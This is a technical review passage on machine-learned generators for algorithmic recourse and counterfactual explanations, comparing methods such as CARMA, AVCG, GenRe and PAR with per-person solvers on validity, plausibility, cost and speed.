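The actor needs the critic because rewards alone don't show which way to change a proposal. Suppose income increases of 1, 2, 3 and 4 thousand have received rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The rewards are flat on both sides of the jump, but the critic fits a smooth curve to them, and the slope of that curve shows that a larger increase is better. The actor works on a compressed version of each record, produced by an autoencoder, a network trained beforehand to compress data and restore it. The implausibility penalty compares the actor's compressed proposal with the result of restoring it and compressing it again, since the two should match for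 records like those in the data.

Because the limits are an input to the network, people can set their own when they ask for recourse, and the network doesn't need retraining. For example, an applicant could say they would study for a master's degree but not a doctorate. These limits are a version of the feasible set A(x) in the per-person problem.

Samoilescu and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, each with five kinds of classifier, and measured the percentage of answers that reached the wanted class:

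| Method | Census income | Breast cancer | Forest cover | Portuguese bank | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic generator | 98.6 | 99.2 | 86.8 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| DiCE, random search | 99.9 | 100 | 92.7 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Nearest real case | 91.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LORE | 18.1 | 26.0 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 9.5 |

LORE fits a simple set of rules around each person. Samoilescu and colleagues cut its search to a tenth of the usual size to save time. They say this had little effect, and they attribute LORE's low scores to rules that describe the classifier poorly.

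The method in the third row is the more instructive comparison. It needs no training and looks up the most similar person in the data who already has the wanted class and meets the limits. Its answers were valid more often than the generator's on four of the five datasets. The generator's advantage is that it makes smaller changes. On the census data, its average change in numerical features was 0.19 standard units, compared with 0.39 for the nearest real case and 1.76 for DiCE. The generator also answered all the test cases, up to 1,000 per dataset, within a few seconds, while the other methods had up to 10 seconds for each case.

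An organisation that has trained a generator this way can still query the classifier, so it can test every answer before sending it. On the forest data, it could run a per-person search for the 13% of cases that fail and keep the generator's speed for the rest.

Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*, published in November, apply almost the same design to series such as heartbeats and engine-sensor readings, but without the limits. They train for 50,000 steps per dataset. On average across 13 datasets, 95% of answers changed the classifier's decision, and most datasets were between 80% and 100%. They compared it with four per-person methods: TimeX, Info-CELS, Glacier and the search of Wachter and colleagues. TimeX and Info-CELS often came close to 100% but fell below 70% on some datasets, and Glacier dropped to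 zero on some.

The generator changed the series more in total than most of the other methods did, because restoring a compressed series spreads each change over many time steps. Three standard outlier detectors still rated its series as more realistic overall. When training did not reuse stored trials, validity on the weaker datasets fell to about 50%.

The generator produces each counterfactual in milliseconds. But when Li and colleagues included training time, the per-person methods could be faster on small datasets, such as those with 28 to 150 test cases. On medium-sized datasets, the generator's total time was competitive and often lower, and on the largest, with 1,320 to 2,850 test cases, the generator was the fastest method. These counterfactuals explain a prediction but don't offer recourse, because people can't change their heartbeat to match a recommended one.

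### One small change at a time

Verma and colleagues' FastAR method (2022) instead trains a policy to change one feature at a time until the classifier's answer changes. The policy learns by trial and error and can follow rules such as never lowering a person's age, but the method has to divide every feature into discrete values.

*Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (Saleem, Raza and Williams, July 2026) builds on this design. Its policy has two actions for each changeable feature, a small step up and a small step down. When the predicted class changes, the policy receives a reward of 10, minus a penalty for the number of features changed and another for the distance travelled. If it runs out of steps first, it receives −1. Each penalty is at most about 1, so reaching the other class affects the reward far more than keeping the changes few and small.

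Saleem and colleagues' new idea is to include the classifier's current prediction among the policy's inputs. On seven datasets, this raised validity from 88–99% to 95–100%. DiCE and ReLAX, an earlier reinforcement-learning method that picks both a feature and the size of its change, reached 100% validity on every dataset they were tested on. The new policy changed fewer features than both on four datasets, and ReLAX changed the fewest on some of the others.

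The improvement may not carry over to recourse. An episode ends as soon as the predicted class changes, so until then the added input always contains the person's starting class. Saleem and colleagues trained and tested on people from both classes, so this input indicated whether the policy should push towards approval or away from it. A lender only needs to push applicants towards approval. If it trained a policy on refused applicants alone, the input would be the same for all of them and could not help.

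Saleem and colleagues do not report how long their method takes to recommend a change. The policy needs a pass through the network and a query to the classifier at every step. On four datasets, a step moves a numerical feature by only 1% of its range, so moving one feature by half its range takes 50 steps. This is probably still fast, but the other generators need only one pass.

### Counting an action's downstream effects

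All the generators so far treat features as separately adjustable, although raising one often raises another. Suppose an applicant needs her income and savings to rise by a total of 3 thousand, and each extra 1 thousand of income adds 0.5 thousand to her savings. If cost is the sum of the squared changes she makes herself, in thousands, a generator that ignores the link will recommend raising each by 1.5, at a cost of 4.5. She could instead raise only her income, by 2, which would raise her savings by 1, at a cost of 4.

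In *CARMA*, Majumdar and Valera (2024) train a generator that accounts for such links. They start from a causal graph, an expert's diagram of which features affect which. A neural network called a causal normalizing flow then learns the strength of the links from ordinary data. It also estimates the background factors that the features don't explain for each person, to calculate what would happen to that person after a change.

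CARMA trains two networks together on refused people. The mask network gives each changeable feature a probability that the person should act on it, and the action network chooses the new values. The flow then calculates the effects on the remaining features, and the classifier scores the result. The loss adds up the squared changes in the features acted on, a penalty when the classifier's score falls short of a safety margin, and a penalty when the mask probabilities stray from a preset value. The yes/no decision to act on a feature has no gradient, so the program makes it at random but computes gradients as if it had used the probability. Training also needs gradients from the classifier and the flow.

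Majumdar and Valera compared CARMA with a per-person search that knows the true causal equations, and with DiCE-VAE, an amortised generator without a causal model. These are the results for 2,364 loan applicants:

| Method | Cost | Features acted on, of 4 | Average score afterwards | Recourse found | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with true equations | 6.25 | 1.88 | 0.63 | 100% | 53.6 s |
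| CARMA | 6.69 | 2.89 | 0.85 | 99.9% | 1.2 ms |
| DiCE-VAE | 13.32 | 4.00 | 0.96 | nearly 100% | 0.5 ms |

(The running text of the paper gives 5.19 and 7.13 as the costs of the search and CARMA. The figures here are from its results table.)

CARMA was about 46,000 times faster than the search, and more than 99.9% of its recommendations also worked under the true equations. On six smaller artificial datasets, the search took 8 to 14 seconds per person and CARMA took about a millisecond. CARMA's average cost was slightly lower on two of them. An exact search would have found the lowest possible cost, so either the search was approximate or the two costs were not quite comparable.

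The preset mask probability is normally 0.5, which draws the network towards choosing each feature half the time and doesn't favour short lists. This may be one reason CARMA acts on more features than the search does. Lowering the probability for a feature makes the network choose it less often, and Majumdar and Valera do this in a case study for features that people find hard to change.

The comparison with DiCE-VAE is less clear. Majumdar and Valera don't report how many of DiCE-VAE's recommendations would work under the true equations, which would show what the causal model adds. DiCE-VAE's cost is higher at least partly because it changes all four features and goes well past the boundary, and a generator can avoid both without causal information.

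All the test data came from known equations, so the causal graph was certain to be right. A lender would have to draw its own graph and might draw it wrongly. In the example above, if higher income did not lead to higher savings, the applicant would earn 2 more, end up 1 short, and be refused again. The flow also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences two features at once. CARMA has no term for implausibility. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) adds one to its objective.

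### Training against many classifiers

A generator trained against one classifier may give advice that only just satisfies it. Lenders retrain their models, and the decision boundary may have moved by the time the applicant has followed the advice. *AVCG* (Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin, September 2026) trains the generator against a distribution of classifiers that could plausibly have come from the same data. The penalty for missing the wanted decision is the average of −log P over these classifiers, where P is the probability that a classifier gives to that decision. One further term penalises distance from the person's original record, and another keeps the generator's random inputs close to a standard distribution. Different random inputs produce alternative recommendations for the same person.

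For the same average probability, the logarithm makes the average penalty larger when the classifiers disagree. If two classifiers give one recommended state probabilities of 0.99 and 0.45, the average probability is 0.72, but the second classifier rejects that state. If both give another state 0.70, the average is lower, but both accept it. The average penalty is 0.40 for the first state and 0.36 for the second, so training favors the second.

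Duell and colleagues obtain the many classifiers by applying dropout to one trained network, since each random choice of neurons to switch off gives a slightly different classifier. A stricter version keeps only the variants whose error is close to the best. They then test whether the recourse also satisfies five separately trained networks. The percentages of those networks that accept it are:

| Method | Census income | Breast cancer | Heart disease | Spam | Digit images | Photographs |
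|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVCG, all variants | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 77 |
| Schut and colleagues | 95 | 66 | 100 | 77 | 25 | 12 |
| QUCE | 88 | 99 | 93 | 53 | 33 | 25 |
| Batten and colleagues | 75 | 66 | 59 | 76 | 2 | 7 |

The other three methods search separately for each person and allow for uncertainty about the classifier. The search of Wachter and colleagues, which does not allow for this uncertainty, reached 55%, 34% and 41% on the first three datasets. A conditional autoencoder, which learns what accepted people look like without using the classifier, reached 22%, 38% and 21%. On the original classifier, AVCG produced valid results for every test case in all four tabular datasets, and the three searches in the table did so for between 55% and 100% of cases.

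AVCG takes about 1 millisecond per answer, and the three searches take 8 to 96 milliseconds on the tabular data. This gap is much smaller than in the CounteRGAN and CARMA comparisons. Duell and colleagues' implementation of Wachter and colleagues' search took 41 milliseconds per person on the heart-disease data, while Nemirovsky and colleagues' implementation took 1.2 seconds on the diabetes data, although both datasets are small. The speed advantage therefore depends a good deal on how well the search is programmed.

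Duell and colleagues also give a guarantee that limits the share of classifiers that would reject a recommended state. Suppose the classifiers give the state an average probability of 0.95, with a variance of 0.002, as measured on the census data. A classifier that rejects the state must give it a probability at least 0.45 below the average, and Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of such classifiers to 0.002/0.45², about 1%. This limit applies to a new classifier only if it resembles a random draw from the same set. The separately trained networks for the photographs didn't meet that condition. They accepted the stricter version's recourse in only 32% to 51% of cases, although it was valid for every dropout variant it was tested on, because switching off a few neurons doesn't reproduce the variety that comes from training again. The test also uses the same kind of data each time, so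 it doesn't cover changes in a lender's rules or in the population.

The perfect scores on the census data probably have a simpler explanation as well. AVCG seems to give everybody nearly the same target, a typical high earner, which almost any classifier would accept. Duell and colleagues measure the average distance from each recommended state to the people in the data who have the wanted class. With AVCG this distance averages 8.32 and varies between people by only about 0.05, while for the search by Schut and colleagues it varies by 3.2. Small changes to a person's features had no measurable effect on AVCG's recommendation, and new random numbers made almost no difference. The target could be a long way from where a given person starts. Duell and colleagues include the distance between the two in the training objective but leave it out of their results.

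## Generators trained on accepted and refused cases

A lender usually has a file of applicants' features, each labelled favourable or unfavourable, but no record of what refused applicants did next, so it has no recorded pairs of a person and the change that helped them. It may also lack the actions and costs that a solver needs to compute pairs like those Naggita trains generators on. The generators in the previous section avoid the need for pairs by learning from the classifier's outputs. A lender can also make pairs from the file itself by matching each refused applicant with similar accepted applicants.

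### Choosing a partner for a refused person

Garg, Nagalapatti and Sarawagi (2025), in *From Search to Sampling*, introduced a method of this kind called GenRe. For each refused person x, the program first lists the candidates, who are the people in the file with a favourable label and a classifier score above a threshold γ. It then picks one of them at random as the partner. Candidate i has the probability

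exp(−λ · cost(x, xᵢ)) / Σₖ exp(−λ · cost(x, xₖ))

where the sum runs over all candidates and λ sets how strongly the program prefers low-cost partners.

Suppose λ is 1 and there are three candidates, with costs of 1, 2 and 4. Their weights are e⁻¹ = 0.368, e⁻² = 0.135 and e⁻⁴ = 0.018, which sum to 0.522. Dividing by this total gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The average cost of a partner is 1.36, compared with 1 if the program always picked the nearest candidate.

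A fourth person at a cost of 0.5, with a favourable label but a score below γ, would become the partner 54% of the time without the threshold. The classifier might refuse somebody with the same features, so the generator could be learning from recourse that fails.

Picking at random also makes common states more likely. If there is one candidate at a cost of 1 and ten at a cost of 2, the ten have a combined weight of 1.35, and one of them becomes the partner 79% of the time. With a large file, the distribution of partners approaches

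R(x′ | x) ∝ p(x′) · exp(−λ · cost(x, x′))

where p(x′) is the density of candidates at state x′. The formula therefore combines the three aims of recourse. The density favours plausible states, the exponential favours low-cost ones, and the threshold leaves out states that the classifier scores poorly.

The effect of λ depends on the units of cost. Garg and colleagues train with λ = 5, which gives the probabilities in the example if the costs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. If the costs were 1, 2 and 4, the same λ would make the nearest candidate the partner 99.3% of the time. They also choose only among the K candidates with the largest weights.

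### Training on the pairs and drawing recourse

The pairs train a recourse likelihood model, a network that estimates the probability R(x′ | x) of each partner x′ for a given refused person x. Training raises log R(x′ | x) for the sampled pairs. The same refused person can have different partners, so the network learns a distribution over possible partners. A network trained to give one answer with minimum squared error would learn the average of the partners. If half of them were tenants and half were homeowners, it would recommend a value midway between renting and owning, which matches no real housing status.

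For a new person, GenRe draws ten samples from the network and keeps the one that its own classifier scores highest. If each sample had a 40% chance of being valid, at least one of ten independent samples would be valid 99.4% of the time. The selection ignores cost, so GenRe would keep a state with a score of 0.81 and a cost of 4 over one with a score of 0.80 and a cost of 1.

Garg and colleagues prove that this way of training is consistent, meaning that it approaches the distribution R as the number of accepted cases grows. Their proof treats the sampling as a weighted average over N accepted cases and shows that its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Consistency also requires the average to centre on the right value as N grows. Dividing by the sum of the weights shifts the average slightly, but textbook results for averages of this type show that this shift also shrinks in proportion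 to 1/N, so the conclusion holds.

The result assumes that the accepted cases are a representative sample of the accepted population and that the network is flexible enough to represent R. It doesn't cover the restriction to K candidates if K stays fixed as the file grows. In a file ten times as large, the K nearest candidates would be closer to the refused person, so the partners would gather at the near edge of the accepted group instead of spreading out as R does.

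*CounterFlow* (2026) pairs each image in a random batch with its nearest neighbour from another class. Its network trains on mixtures of the two images and needs no matching after training. *DiCoFlex* (2025) also produces several answers in one pass without constant access to the classifier, and lets users set constraints with each request.

### The likeliest accepted state

GenRe samples from many accepted states near the person. In January 2026, Sabu, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *PAR*, instead defined recourse as the single likeliest accepted state that the person is allowed to reach:

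maximise log p⁺(x′) subject to f(x′) = +1 and x′ ∈ F(x)

Here p⁺ is the distribution of accepted people. F(x) keeps fixed features unchanged, limits how many features change, and can include rules such as "education can rise only if age rises too". Without F(x), everyone would get the same answer.

To calculate p⁺, PAR uses a probabilistic circuit, a model built from weighted averages and products of simple distributions. Suppose accepted people fall into two groups. In the first, which has 60% of them, 80% own a home and 50% have high savings. In the second, 20% own a home and 90% have high savings. If the two features are independent within each group, the probability of a tenant with high savings is

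0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.348

The same calculation gives 0.312 for a homeowner with high savings, 0.248 for a homeowner with low savings and 0.092 for a tenant with low savings. A refused tenant with low savings should therefore save more and keep renting, provided the classifier accepts tenants with high savings. Real circuits nest many such steps but still give exact probabilities and the gradients needed for training.

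PAR sorts each continuous feature into ranges, so its advice might be an income range instead of an exact figure. It then learns one circuit from accepted people and another from refused people. The generator trains on artificial people drawn from these circuits, without using the original data. For each changeable feature, it outputs a probability for every permitted value, and PAR picks the most probable one.

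The training loss penalises refusal by the classifier, too many expected changes, and outputs that do not clearly select one value. It also includes −log p⁺, which favours states that are common among accepted people, and log p⁻, which penalises states that are common among refused people. With equal weights, these two terms add up to −log(p⁺/p⁻). A state with a probability of 0.020 in both groups has a ratio of 1, while one with a probability of 0.015 among accepted people and 0.001 among refused people has a ratio of 15, so these terms favour the second.

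The drawback is that a very rare state can also have a high ratio. For example, a state with a probability of 0.0001 among accepted people and 0.000001 among refused people has a ratio of 100. Sabu and colleagues' experiments show both effects. The following runs had no limit on the number of changes. Implausibility is −log p⁺, so lower is better.

| Data | Repulsion term | Valid | Average score | Implausibility | Features changed |
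|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | yes | 96% | 0.89 | 10.6 | 5.4 |
| Census income | no | 88% | 0.72 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| German credit | yes | 100% | 1.00 | 23.6 | 12.0 |
| German credit | no | 100% | 0.95 | 15.5 | 8.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit | yes | 100% | 0.97 | 23.5 | 7.3 |
| Give Me Some Credit | no | 96% | 0.15 | 11.3 | 4.7 |

(These figures take a tick in the paper's table to mean that a term was switched on. Its caption has the reverse, which would make the complete method the one with every term removed.)

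The repulsion term moves people further into the accepted region, but it makes the recommended states less typical of accepted people and requires more changes. PAR also depends on the classifier during training. When Sabu and colleagues removed the penalty for refusals and kept both density terms, validity was still 87% on the census data but fell to 5% on German credit and 18% on Give Me Some Credit.

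### Conditioning on neighbours

Two refused people with the same fixed features may need different advice, so PAR also gives the generator information about each person's neighbours. It draws a pool of artificial people from p⁺, keeps those whom the classifier accepts, and selects as neighbours the ones that differ from the refused person in the fewest features. For each neighbour, a small network takes the number of differing features and the neighbour's log-probability under p⁺ as inputs. The generator receives the average of the network's outputs.

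Removing the information about neighbours changed the generator's raw outputs considerably. On German credit, more than 94% of them changed by more than 0.5. This shows that the generator uses the neighbours, but not that they improve its advice.

The summary also leaves out which features the neighbours differ in, though it includes how far away they are. The generator's only other inputs are the person's fixed features and the log-probability of their present state under p⁺, so it never receives their income or savings directly. Two people with the same sex and family status and equally distant neighbours would get almost the same target, even if one had a good income and no savings and the other had the reverse. The exception is when a rule such as "age can't fall" excludes that target for one of them.

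This may be why the generator alone changes so many features, on average 4.8 of the 7 changeable ones in the census data. An optional local search reduces the number of changes. If the classifier accepts the generator's answer, the search undoes changes one at a time for as long as the answer stays valid. If the classifier refuses it, the search first tries other values for single features. The search reduced the average from 4.8 to 3.3 changes on the census data, from 6.9 to 3.6 on German credit, and from 4.7 to 2.2 on Give Me Some Credit.

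### Results and comparisons

Sabu and colleagues tested PAR on 47,876 census records, 1,000 German credit applicants and 113,595 borrowers from Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious late payment. They compared it with seven methods, including DiCE and LiCE. LiCE solves an integer program for each person and uses a probabilistic circuit to favour likely states. They measured distance as the scaled total of changes, as Wachter and colleagues do.

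| Data | Method | Valid | Implausibility | Distance | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | PAR | 93.6% | 11.8 | 9.23 | 0.20 |
| Census income | PAR with local search | 98.5% | 11.3 | 6.43 | 1.13 |
| Census income | LiCE | 92.0% | 12.9 | 1.68 | 17.7 |
| Census income | DiCE | 99.8% | 21.3 | 9.10 | 18.4 |
| German credit | PAR | 95.4% | 18.2 | 10.49 | 0.09 |
| German credit | PAR with local search | 100% | 18.9 | 6.00 | 1.02 |
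| German credit | LiCE | 99.1% | 29.5 | 0.47 | 2.9 |
| German credit | DiCE | 100% | 36.0 | 7.04 | 145 |
| Give Me Some Credit | PAR | 85.7% | 17.0 | 11.86 | 0.21 |
| Give Me Some Credit | PAR with local search | 99.2% | 15.1 | 6.28 | 1.26 |
| Give Me Some Credit | LiCE | 6.1% | 27.4 | 15.21 | 122.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit | DiCE | 100% | 31.8 | 23.85 | 27.6 |

All of PAR's recommendations followed the rules about fixed and one-way features, but only 0.6% of DiCE's recommendations on German credit did. LiCE's recommendations required much smaller changes than PAR's on the first two datasets.

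The plausibility figures aren't directly comparable. Sabu and colleagues scored PAR on features sorted into ranges, with a classifier and circuit trained on those ranges, and scored the other methods on the original features. Merging ten equally likely values into one range multiplies the probability by ten, which lowers implausibility by 2.3 per feature even if the advice is the same. German credit has seven numeric features, so merging alone could explain PAR's lead over LiCE there. The times also come from different sources, since Sabu and colleagues took the other methods' times from the LiCE paper. One of those methods, PROPLACE, took 0.25 to 0.35 seconds per person, less than PAR with local search.

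The results on Give Me Some Credit need the most caution. PAR's classifier gave almost everybody an acceptance score close to zero, so Sabu and colleagues lowered the threshold for acceptance to 0.06. Most borrowers in this dataset repaid, so most should have high creditworthiness scores. The labels may have been reversed, in which case the recommendations would make people look more like defaulters.

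*Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan, 2026), a later paper by two of the same researchers, adds to the doubt. It tested LiCE on the same benchmark with a threshold of 0.5. LiCE was valid in 100% of cases on Give Me Some Credit and had an average distance of 10.36 on the census data, compared with 6% and 1.68 in the PAR comparison.

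Garg and colleagues tested GenRe on census income, home-equity credit and COMPAS, a set of arrest records used to predict reoffending. They report that GenRe gave the best trade-off between cost, plausibility and validity among the methods they compared. They don't report how long GenRe takes to produce recourse for one person.

Their comparison also depends on the set-up. CRUDS, one of the other methods, had a validity of 0.98 on COMPAS. In *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026), which reran 27 recourse methods under common conditions, it reached only 0.38 with a linear classifier and 0.56 with a neural network. These figures come from at most 50 people each, but a sample of that size can't explain a gap of more than 40 points. Ahmed and colleagues tested neither GenRe nor PAR, and neither of the two papers by Sabu and colleagues includes GenRe, so nobody has compared the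 two generators directly.

### Reaching a similar target without pairs

TRD, a later method, starts from almost the same formula as GenRe. The formula multiplies the density of accepted people by an exponential of the negative cost. TRD needs no pairs or generator, because a probabilistic circuit can calculate this distribution exactly when the total cost is the sum of a cost for each feature.

If each change has a cost of 1 for the refused tenant with low savings in the earlier example, the program multiplies the probability of every changed value by e⁻¹ within each group and then adjusts the sizes of the groups, from 60% and 40% to 57% and 43%. The new distribution gives 36% to saving more, 26% to buying a home, 12% to doing both and 26% to changing nothing. The program draws samples from it and discards any that the classifier refuses.

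TRD draws 10,000 samples for each person, groups the valid ones and returns a typical example of each group. This takes less than a second on a laptop, and everybody in the three tabular tests received at least one valid recommendation that followed the rules. When Sabu and colleagues raised the strength of the preference for small changes from 0.6 to 4 on the census data, the average distance fell from 13.4 to 9.7, but the share of people with a valid recommendation fell from 100% to 58%. Most of the samples were so close to the person's present state that the classifier refused them. GenRe's threshold γ guards against this problem during training by excluding low-scoring partners.

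### Nobody is known to have made the move

The partner in a constructed pair is a real person whom the classifier scores well, so the recommended state is at least possible for somebody. But the data don't show whether anyone has ever moved from the refused person's state to the partner's.

Suppose a lender takes a snapshot of its 100 customers' savings in each of two years, and both times 50 have low savings and 50 have high savings. Perhaps nobody's savings changed, or perhaps 25 people built up their savings while 25 others spent theirs. The snapshots are the same either way, so GenRe would make the same pairs and PAR would learn the same circuits. DDAR, which learns from individual histories, would give the move from low to high savings an infinite cost in the first case and a cost of 0.69 in the second. Adding more customers to the snapshots wouldn't distinguish the two cases. GenRe's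 consistency result doesn't solve this either, because it only guarantees that the network learns the distribution that the matching defines.

Madaan and Bedathur's loan data show how much the difference can matter. These are the scores of three methods on their two measures of implausibility, where lower is better:

| Method | Implausible for anybody | Implausible as this person's next state |
|---|---|---|
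| DDAR | 21.3 | 29.3 |
| FACE | 26.1 | 72.4 |
| SCD | 26.5 | 90.8 |

FACE and SCD recommended states that were nearly as plausible as DDAR's but far less likely as next steps. DDAR has a built-in advantage on the second measure, and Madaan and Bedathur didn't test GenRe or PAR. But GenRe and PAR, like FACE and SCD, learn only which states people are in, not how they move between them, so they could also recommend plausible states that are unlikely next steps.

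The cost function is supposed to fill this gap, but a small distance can correspond to a difficult change. For example, a clerk may differ from a doctor only in occupation and education. PAR's rule linking education to age excludes some impossible changes, but any increase in age satisfies it, so a recommendation could combine several years of study with a much smaller increase in age.

If some refused applicants later applied again, a lender could use their records to test its constructed pairs. It could check how often people in the first state of a pair had moved towards the second, and remove pairs where no returning applicant had come close to making the change.

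## When a learned generator is preferable to solving for each person

A solver does the same amount of computation for every refused person, while a generator does nearly all of its computation during training. The generator therefore saves time overall only if enough people need recourse.

### The break-even number

Suppose a solver makes the training pairs. Let M be the number of pairs, s the time for one solve, T the training time and p the time for one prediction. Solving for N new people takes N·s. With a generator, the pairs take M·s, training takes T and the predictions take N·p. The two totals are equal when

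N = (M·s + T) / (s − p)

Take invented figures of 40,000 pairs, 2 seconds per solve, 4 hours (14,400 seconds) of training and 0.001 seconds per prediction. The work before the first answer takes 80,000 + 14,400 = 94,400 seconds, and the generator then saves 1.999 seconds per person, so it breaks even after about 47,200 people. If the pairs come free from records, it has to recover only the training time, and about 7,200 people are enough. The result depends heavily on the speed of the solver:

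| Time per solve | Break-even with solver-made pairs | Break-even with free pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 1,640,000 people | 1,600,000 people |
| 0.1 seconds | 185,900 people | 145,500 people |
| 2 seconds | 47,200 people | 7,200 people |
| 60 seconds | 40,200 people | 240 people |

If the solver makes the training pairs, the generator must serve at least 40,000 new people before it saves time, however slow the solver is, because making each pair takes as long as solving for a new person.

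Training pairs also take no extra computation if an organisation has been solving real cases anyway and has kept the answers. A lender could solve its first 40,000 cases, train a generator on them, and recover the training time after 7,200 more. This works only while the classifier, the actions and their costs stay the same. A lender that refuses 1,000 people a month and revises its classifier every year has only 12,000 people per version, so a generator trained on specially made pairs would never save as much time as it took to make the pairs and train it.

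In this example, all the solving takes about 26 hours on one computer, which most lenders could easily manage. For them, a better reason to use a generator is to shorten the wait for each answer. A two-second wait doesn't matter for a letter, but it would annoy an applicant trying out dozens of different limits on a web page.

### Measured times

Naggita and colleagues say their generators need less computation because they don't solve a new optimisation problem for each person. They describe the laptop and optimisation software they used, but report no times for solving, training or prediction.

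A rough count suggests that training was slow. The largest network has nearly 16 million weights, and training needs about six arithmetic operations per weight for each pair in each pass. Making 5,000 passes over 40,692 pairs would therefore take about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. A six-core laptop processor like the one used would need about 11 hours at its theoretical top speed, though training may have stopped early.

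The times given earlier for three generators that learn from the classifier's answers show how much the break-even number can vary. These generators need no pairs, so the number is T / (s − p). The number of people needed to make up for each hour of training is one hour divided by the time saved per person.

| Comparison | Search | Generator | People needed per hour of training |
|---|---|---|---|
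| Majumdar and Valera, loans | 53.6 s | 1.2 ms | 67 |
| Nemirovsky and colleagues, diabetes | 1.2 s | 1.5 ms | 3,000 |
| Duell and colleagues, heart disease | 41 ms | 1 ms | 90,000 |

In another field, *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) reports that 17 hours of training cut the time per problem from 18 seconds to 1.1. The time saved exceeds the training time after about 3,600 problems. The project also trained the full model five times and about 20 other models during development. An organisation building its first generator should expect similar extra work.

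*Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) counts calls to a compute-intensive scoring program instead of seconds. Training takes about 50,000 calls, as many as separate searches for about 100 molecules at about 500 calls each. An organisation that pays for each classifier query could make the same comparison using queries.

The comparison is also fair only if the per-person method is a good one. Chuang and colleagues report times and errors for methods that score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. A standard per-person method took 0.99 seconds with an error of 0.0021, and an improved one took 0.014 seconds with an error of 0.0019. A trained network took 0.00015 seconds with an error of 0.007. It was 6,600 times faster than the standard method but only 94 times faster than the improved one, and it was less accurate than both.

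*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) warns that training the model often takes more computation than solving the original problems. Solvers are also improving. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021) cites an estimate that better integer programming methods have cut the effort for the same problems by a factor of 10¹¹. It also introduces a formulation for classifiers made of many decision trees that needs exponentially fewer yes/no variables than earlier ones and still finds the optimum. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada search only the parts of the feature space that contain real people. Their search is very fast even for large forests, but a smaller change may exist outside those parts.

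### Solving once and looking up the answer

When many people share the same profile, an organisation may be able to solve once per profile and store the answers instead of training a generator. In the health survey that Naggita and colleagues used, about 239,600 people failed the check but had only 13,799 different profiles, so each solve would serve about 17 people on average. Producing the generator's training pairs already took 11,039 of those solves, so the generator saved at most the other 2,760.

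The food recommendations allow a larger cut in the number of solves, because the best foods depend only on how far a person's score falls short. Suppose the cheapest package for somebody 1 point short raises the score by 3 points. It is also the cheapest for everyone between 1 and 3 points short, because any cheaper package that worked for them would also work for the first person. The program can sort people by shortfall, solve for the smallest, give the same package to everyone it covers, and solve again for the next person. In the body-mass data with food prices, each package is best for 297 people on average, so roughly 140 solves could replace 40,692.

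Neither shortcut helps much when there are 100 requirements, because few people share a profile. A fast generator would be most useful in that case, but Naggita and colleagues' generators were also least accurate there.

### What solving keeps

A solver can prove that no recourse costs less than the one it found. In the earlier example, A fulfils requirements 2 and 3 at a cost of 3, B fulfils 3 and 4 at a cost of 4, C fulfils 4 at a cost of 2, and D fulfils 2, 3 and 4 at a cost of 6. Person (1,0,0,0) needs all three requirements. If requirement 2 is given a value of 3, requirement 3 a value of 0 and requirement 4 a value of 2, then no action costs less than the total value of the requirements it fulfils, which is 3 for A, 2 for B, 2 for C and 5 for D. Any package that fulfils all three requirements must therefore cost at least 5. A and C together cost 5, so no package costs less.

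Integer programming software calculates lower limits of this kind as it searches, and it stops when the best package it has found matches the limit. A generator doesn't calculate such a limit for its output.

A solver can also use a new rule immediately. If the check drops requirement 4, somebody deletes one constraint and the next solve returns A at a cost of 3. A generator would keep recommending A and C at a cost of 5 until somebody retrained it on new pairs. If the check added a requirement, many of the generator's recommendations would fail. Naggita and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave generators that can withstand such changes to future work.

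A solver is also equally exact for everyone. In data on five groups with unequal access to actions, the generator's accuracy ranged from 77% to 93% and was highest in the most fortunate group.

### People who have no recourse

Naggita and colleagues consider it an advantage that their generators always give an answer, whereas the feature-by-feature solver sometimes returns nothing. This helps only when the person has recourse that the solver failed to find, because any answer is wrong for a person who has none.

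The experiments couldn't show the difference because the foods have no upper limits and, with 100 random actions, at least one almost certainly fulfils each health requirement. But if the survey's stroke question were treated realistically, nobody who has had a stroke could pass the check. The generator would still recommend a package to them because it cannot output "none".

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) shows that people without recourse can be common. One of its examples records whether each person has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both answers can change from no to yes but never back. The most accurate classifier refuses only the 42 of 150 people for whom both answers are yes. They can't change either answer, so they have no recourse, although 15 of them would repay.

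Kothari and colleagues find these people by listing every state each person could reach, called the reachable set. A program repeatedly solves for the smallest permitted change, records it, and rules it out until none is left. It then runs the classifier on each state. If the classifier rejects them all, the person has no recourse. The lists grow exponentially with the number of features, so the program handles groups of features separately when people can change them independently.

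Kothari and colleagues applied this to three credit datasets, using only constraints that hold for everyone, such as that an account can't get two years older without its owner doing the same. These are the percentages of refused people who had no recourse:

| Data | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
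| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

Personal limits would raise these figures further. A generator that always answers would give useless advice to all of these people.

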